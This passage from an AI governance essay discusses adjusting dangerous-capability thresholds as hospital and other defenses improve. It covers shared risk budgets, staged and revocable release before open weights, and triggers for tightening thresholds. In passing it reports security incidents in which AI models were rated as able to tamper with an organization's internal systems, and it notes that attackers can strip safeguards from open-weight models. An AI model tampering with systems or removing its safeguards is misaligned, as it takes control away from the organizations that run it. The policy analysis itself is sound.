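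Waiting has many precedents, including the 90 days that maintainers normally get to repair a software flaw and OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it would meet safety standards (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). That condition concerns Anthropic's own progress, but a developer could similarly make a higher threshold depend on hospitals' progress.

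### Sharing one account

The three developers could have kept total risk level by dividing the room that better defenses create. A regulator or joint body would have estimated the room once for all three, and each developer would have used a share of it. With equal shares, each would have received one more unit instead of taking three.

Emissions trading works in a similar way. A government caps total pollution, and companies need permits for their share. Inspectors can measure tons of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed unit for dangerous AI capability.

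Developers would also argue over how to divide the shares. Equal shares would give a small newcomer as much as the market leader, while shares based on past releases would give the most to the companies that have already added the most risk. Some developers will stay outside the system, perhaps in other countries. If an outsider takes two of the three new units, the members have only one left between them, so the body in charge would have to estimate the outsiders' exposure before handing out any shares.

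Anthropic writes that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It thinks the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. This could still fail if the third party judged each argument separately, because it might let all three developers rely on the same improvement in hospital security. To prevent that, it would need to keep a running total of the risk from all the developers.

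A binding system could suit the developers too, as requirements on both companies did in the model by Laufer and colleagues. The companies in that model were business partners, while the three developers compete, but competitors also have reason to accept a limit if they know the others must keep to it.

### Widening revocable access first

If a developer overestimates the defenses, it will do far less damage with a model it can still restrict. Suppose a higher threshold leads to ten more break-ins a month than expected. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, notices after three months and restricts it, there will have been 30 extra break-ins. If the model is open-weight and remains useful to attackers for three years, there will have been 360. So a developer could raise the threshold for vetted users first, then for everyone who uses its service, and only later for open weights.

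According to Tse and colleagues, GLM-5.3 was released in stages, roughly in the following order. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings because it could be misused. The developer then broadened access, including through an online service, and released the full weights only once the safety evaluations and other preparations were complete. The stages depended on what testers learned about the model, not on whether hospitals had become safer, but a developer could also wait until hospitals were safer before releasing the weights.

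Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than one on a company's servers, because the developer has to judge it by the most a well-funded attacker could get out of it with further training. Such a rule would affect models that companies already publish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge about biological risks.

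How much lower the threshold should be depends partly on whether safeguards still deter misuse once people can remove them. In the main example, Commey assumes that they deter 62% of misuse by opportunists, who lack the skill or patience to remove them. But Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for anyone to download. If altered copies are easy to find, 62% is probably too high.

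Releasing open weights last delays their benefits. Some users have to keep sensitive data on their own premises or lack a reliable internet connection, and some safety research requires the weights themselves. Open weights can also improve the defenses that the threshold depends on, because defenders can adapt the model to their own systems and respond faster. Bernardi and colleagues add that as society adapts, it can get more of the benefits of open models with less of the harm. That supports publishing weights once the defenses have been shown to work, rather than withholding them permanently.

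### Setting triggers for lowering the threshold

When a developer raises its threshold, it can also calculate how much protection the new level needs. If exposure has grown to m times its old level, risk stays at or below its old level only while defenses, after any offset, still remove at least 1 − 1/m of the harm per unit of exposure. That is a third if exposure has grown by half, and half if it has doubled. The developer could then commit to lowering the threshold, or adding safeguards, whenever tests show that protection has fallen below that figure. This addresses the danger that a threshold raised when defenses improve will stay up after they weaken.

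To avoid withdrawing and restoring a model every few weeks, the developer could require a higher level of protection to restore the model than to keep it available. For example, it could restrict the model when protection falls below 33% and restore it only when protection is back above 40%. Customers, including some defenders, would still sometimes lose a tool they rely on.

Nuclear regulation provides a precedent for tightening rules after approval. American regulators use their safety goals to help decide whether licensed plants must meet new requirements, as Koessler and colleagues describe. AI companies have also become stricter in response to evidence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to reassess its safeguards if new evidence emerges. In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and security after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs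 that Astra might be Critical. The same month, Anthropic raised its risk rating for harms such as an AI tampering with an organization's systems from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It did so because of a series of security incidents involving its own models. These changes all followed from what the companies learned about their own models. A trigger based on outside defenses would need equally prompt information from hospitals, software companies and DNA sellers.

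The main drawback is that a company has an incentive not to find that a trigger has been met if meeting it would be expensive. GovAI reports that this was one justification for rewriting Anthropic's policy in 2026. Under the old rules, a model that reached a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that one had. A company that has to withdraw a popular product when hospital defenses weaken would likewise have an incentive to test those defenses rarely, or to test them at the best hospitals.

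Outsiders could do the measuring instead. Anthropic already has rules for choosing people to review its risk reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on working with companies like it. About once a year, Anthropic also pays for an outside check on whether it has followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't cover results. Reviewers of a moving threshold would have to find out how often attacks on real hospitals still succeed.

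For an open-weight model, a trigger can stop only the next release. Tse and colleagues say that if a developer decides after release that such a model is unacceptably dangerous, the wider ecosystem has to respond. Hospitals would then have to repair the defenses whose failure set off the trigger, while attackers still had the model.
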